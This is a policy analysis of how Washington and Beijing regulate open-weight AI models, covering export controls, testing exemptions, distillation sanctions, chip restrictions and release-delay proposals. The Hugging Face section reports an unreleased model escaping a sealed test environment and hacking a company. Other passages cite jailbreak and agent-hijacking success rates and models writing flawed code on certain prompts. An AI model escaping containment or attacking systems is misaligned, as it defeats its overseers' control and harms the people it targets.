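| NTIA report (US) | July 2024 | None, as it only gave advice | Never binding |
| AI diffusion rule (US) | January 2025 | None, as it covered only closed models | Dropped in May 2025 |
| AI Action Plan (US) | July 2025 | Encourages publication | Policy, not law |
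| Testing under Executive Order 14409 (US) | June 2026 | None, as open models are exempt | Voluntary, text not public |
| Sanctions over distillation (US) | July 2026 | Would hit the developer, not existing copies | Still a threat in the latest reports |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (US) | August 2026 | Would promote American open models | In committee |
| Revised export catalogue (China) | October 2026 | Would require licences for the largest and strongest models | Draft, with temporary registration in force |

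### From export licences to encouragement

American export law generally leaves out technology that anyone can already obtain, so the Commerce Department could not easily require a licence for a file on a public website. House members from both parties tried to change this in May 2024 by introducing the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the department require licences for exporting AI systems that threatened national security. A House committee approved the bill, but the full House never voted on it.

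NTIA wrote its July 2024 report in response to an executive order by President Biden. It advised the government to collect evidence about open models, work out what findings would justify restrictions, and be ready to act on them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule shortly before Biden left office, two months after the news about ChatBIT. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for firms from the United States and close allies. The rule exempted published weights, but this had little effect at the time. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, well below the threshold.

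The rule also exempted any closed model that was weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download the open model instead. A company that published the weights of a very strong model would therefore have loosened the controls on its competitors' closed models too. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows officials' focus shifting from protecting a lead in capabilities to protecting a lead in adoption. The ENFORCE Act's sponsors had wanted to keep American capabilities from rivals. In the plan, the White House wrote that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", as Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and promised to help start-ups and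 researchers get computing power.

### Washington's response to Kimi K3

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic warned about the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same month, the US briefly restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Officials could enforce the restriction because Fable was closed and Anthropic controlled the accounts.

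After Kimi K3 came out in July, the administration split over how to respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios reportedly favoured a harsher approach to Chinese AI firms, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping their models available. On 22 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were options against firms that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale.

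The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A listing does not make it illegal to run a model that the organisation has already published. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, and American companies have kept using its models. Full financial sanctions would do more damage, because they can bar Americans from paying a company. They could stop Microsoft or Amazon from signing the revenue-sharing deal that Moonshot wants, but K3 would stay on the servers where it is already installed.

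Beijing vowed to retaliate, according to Semafor. On 16 October, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described American sanctions as potential. The Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the best known of them, the data-centre company Megaspeed, faced allegations about restricted chips, not distillation.

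*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies dated 24 July and published by Microsoft, asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. The companies want targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models that don't restrict ordinary distillation. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter doesn't mention China, so its arguments apply to Kimi K3 as well as American models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on X to oppose a possible ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).

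The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI joined after the first version appeared, and the later list also includes Google and SpaceX. Anthropic is the only leading American developer missing from it. Many signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build applications, so they profit from free models whoever makes them. OpenAI and Google have more to lose from cheap competition, but the letter contains no request for them to publish anything.

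On 4 August White House officials told leading American developers that the new testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The programme is voluntary, so the exemption removed no obligation. The US government also cannot make a Beijing company submit a model before release, although CAISI can test one as soon as it is available, as it did with K3.

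The exemption makes less sense for American open models. Their developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more than it does for closed models. Amodei has called for mandatory government tests of both open and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, responding to such proposals in general, said regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

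The main proposal on open weights in Congress is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced on 27 August. It would direct the Commerce Department to find and help remove barriers to using American open models, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The department would also publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries" on cost, performance, censorship and security risks. Evans's summary includes no ban and no money for training models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* called the bill a double standard for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

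A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The bill's aim has some Democratic support. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to lead in open-source AI and would be wrong to ban Chinese models. He wants a federal agency to test all models for safety, wherever they come from.

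### Beijing's version of the problem

In early July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said that Chinese authorities had discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 17 July, Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation". China has also founded an international body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Restricting the best Chinese models would make it harder to present China as the country that shares its AI.

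On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export freely. Of these, 23 concern AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

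- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

The training threshold is the one American officials used in their abandoned rule. No released Chinese model is near it, as the largest training runs in China have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. The size threshold would cover Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max if they were new. The top-ten condition could cover many smaller models, because the draft does not specify a ranking and a high place on one measure may be enough.

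"Core technology" includes weights, source code, architecture and methods for training a model or running it faster. Weights and architecture that a firm has already published fall outside the controls, but its training code usually stays private and would need a licence. The draft therefore protects much of the know-how that would help a foreign laboratory build its own model, even where it does not control the finished model.

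For open releases, the ministry proposes automatic licences, which let an export proceed once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A new flagship model is not public until its release, so the exemption for published technology could not cover it, and its developer would presumably need one of these licences. Even if officials approved every application, they would learn about major releases in advance and have a procedure that they could later tighten.

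Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, but selling access from servers in China would not. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence for deployment abroad if it owns the infrastructure. The deployment rule could affect Moonshot's plans more than the treatment of downloads. If Moonshot gave an American cloud company the weights of its next flagship before publishing them, it would probably need an ordinary licence.

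Models trained on sensitive data would face stricter limits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, wrote in November that the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data". Models trained on the broader category of "important data" would need a licence unless the data was legally public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met other conditions. The limits could apply even if the data never left China. USCC expects data from Chinese factories and logistics networks to improve the country's models. If officials classed that data as important, a developer that used much of it might find it harder to publish its model.

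Neither the draft nor the automatic licences had become law when the firm wrote, two days after the comment period closed. The only measure in force was a temporary duty to register exports, which began on 16 October. It covers licensing technology to foreigners, and the registration form also includes exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. The duty did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of its flagship K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It is not publicly known whether the company registered the release.

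The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical systems. Trade may be another motive. Beijing has used the same catalogue to control rare-earth processing and battery materials, for which foreign buyers depend on China. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), the trade expert Wendy Cutler describes the draft as a new tool for controlling how much China exports and to whom. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautions in the same article that export controls usually don't amount to a ban.

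Chinese firms and their government now want partly different things, as Meta and Washington once did. Publishing K3 brought Moonshot users, investors and outside help with its software. If China had kept such models private, Thinking Machines and Cursor would have had a weaker model to work with. But the harm to China's national position is still fairly small, because the leading American laboratories already have better closed models. The harm would grow if a Chinese firm reached the frontier and published its models.

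Tighter controls could also reduce China's adoption lead. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Alibaba models may become unsure about future releases. They can keep the models they have, but buyers choosing a supplier also care about the next version. Meanwhile, the draft rules may speed up publication, because firms have a reason to release large models before the final rules arrive, according to ChinaTalk.

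### The case for restrictions

The case for restricting American open models is that releasing them helps a rival state while the firm loses little. This case was strongest when American open models were the best available. Opponents reply that rivals have substitutes, which was only partly convincing in 2024, when Llama 3.1 was ahead of China's own open models. The reply is much stronger now, because a ban on publishing Muse Spark Open would have left both Chinese and American developers with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

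Most supporters of restrictions have therefore turned to Chinese models used in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem is the models' Chinese origin, not their openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* collects the evidence for this view. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Attempts to hijack agents built on DeepSeek models were also 12 times as likely to succeed.

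The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and reported that code from three of them had more security flaws if the prompt gave the US government as the user's employer.

These results are a good reason to check code from Chinese models before using it in a bank or a power station. They are weaker evidence of deliberate sabotage, because training a model to avoid political subjects could also make it behave oddly around them. The Manhattan Institute suggests that weak safeguards may be deliberate Chinese policy, but a developer that spent little on safety training would get the same result. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. Openness does not explain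 the weak safeguards either, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. An American host can run the model without any connection to its developer, which addresses the worry about data reaching China. The worry about flawed code remains, because the model would write the same code on any server.

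A ban would also be hard to enforce against private copies, and it would raise costs for American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models. It would not help the American capability lead, because Chinese laboratories would train their next models either way. A narrower rule for government agencies and critical infrastructure would address most of the documented security risks with far fewer drawbacks.

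### Hugging Face and the defensive value of open models

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known evidence that open models help defenders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, after commercial models refused to help. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said they could not have analysed the attack through a paid interface.

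The attacker and the tools that failed the defenders were all closed models, which supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe. The case also shows why a ban on Chinese models could hurt American companies that have no equally good domestic substitute.

But the defenders' problem was refusals, which a closed developer could solve by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less. Anthropic already gives selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work. Such a programme would have to approve users before an emergency, and it might leave out small organisations. Anyone can use an open model without approval, but that is equally useful to attackers, and one incident isn't enough to tell which side gains more.

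### More American open models

Supporters of domestic releases argue that developers will use somebody's open models and that these should be American. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. American firms could win back some users just by relaxing their licence terms. Developers also adopted gpt-oss quickly, which shows that there is demand for American models.

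An American firm that published a model weaker than China's best open models would give away little of the national lead. But if the policy of promoting open models succeeded, and an American open model outperformed every Chinese open model, it would be the best model a Chinese company or army could download, as Llama 3.1 once was. A government that promotes open models should therefore expect to lose some of its capability lead as it gains a lead in adoption, though Chinese engineers now have less to learn from a release than they did in 2023.

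It is also unclear what would persuade the strongest American developers to release their model weights. They make money by selling access, so removing barriers to adoption, as Evans proposes, gives them no new reason to release the weights of their flagship models. Public computing power would help universities and start-ups more, but their models would probably stay some way behind the frontier.

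### Publishing late, after tests

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can work together, so the leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour (protection from liability) that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, each laboratory be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests. The institute thinks regular releases would help developers plan, because they now can't tell whether an American firm will follow one open model with another.

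The delay would have to be short. Suppose the best Chinese open model is six months behind the American frontier. A laboratory that published its frontier models after nine months would offer nothing better than developers could get from China. If it published after four months, it would have the best open model, and Chinese users would move two months closer to the frontier. In general, the most that a release can add to the models a rival can use is

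months gained = lag of the rival's best available model − delay before release

The formula leaves out what the rival's engineers would learn from the weights, and the more thorough distillation that the laboratories fear.

At recent release rates, a laboratory would usually have a newer flagship after four months. It would still lose revenue, because the free older model would limit what customers will pay for the new one. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to a firm's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

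The bargain also makes cooperation against theft depend on the laboratories publishing, although Congress has a reason to allow that cooperation anyway if it protects the whole country. A laboratory that valued the safe harbour less than its lost sales would refuse the bargain, and the country would get neither benefit. With or without the bargain, Congress could require independent tests of American open models before release, as Khanna and Amodei want for models of every kind.

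### Relying on chip controls

The remaining option is to let firms publish model weights but restrict China's access to chips, which it cannot get by downloading a model. Officials would not have to judge each release, and American developers would remain free to compete for users. Zuckerberg in effect supported this option in August 2026, when he favoured both open weights and export controls.

The US government has not applied the controls consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Moonshot reportedly has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, a substantial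 part of its capacity.

The department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress want to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both support including chip restrictions in the bill, but Congress had not passed them by the start of December.

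Chip controls take time to work, and they do little about a small model that runs on a laptop or a factory computer. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead in capability, but they may also give Chinese firms another reason to compete for adoption by releasing open weights, because foreign hosts can then serve the customers that a firm like Moonshot lacks the chips for.
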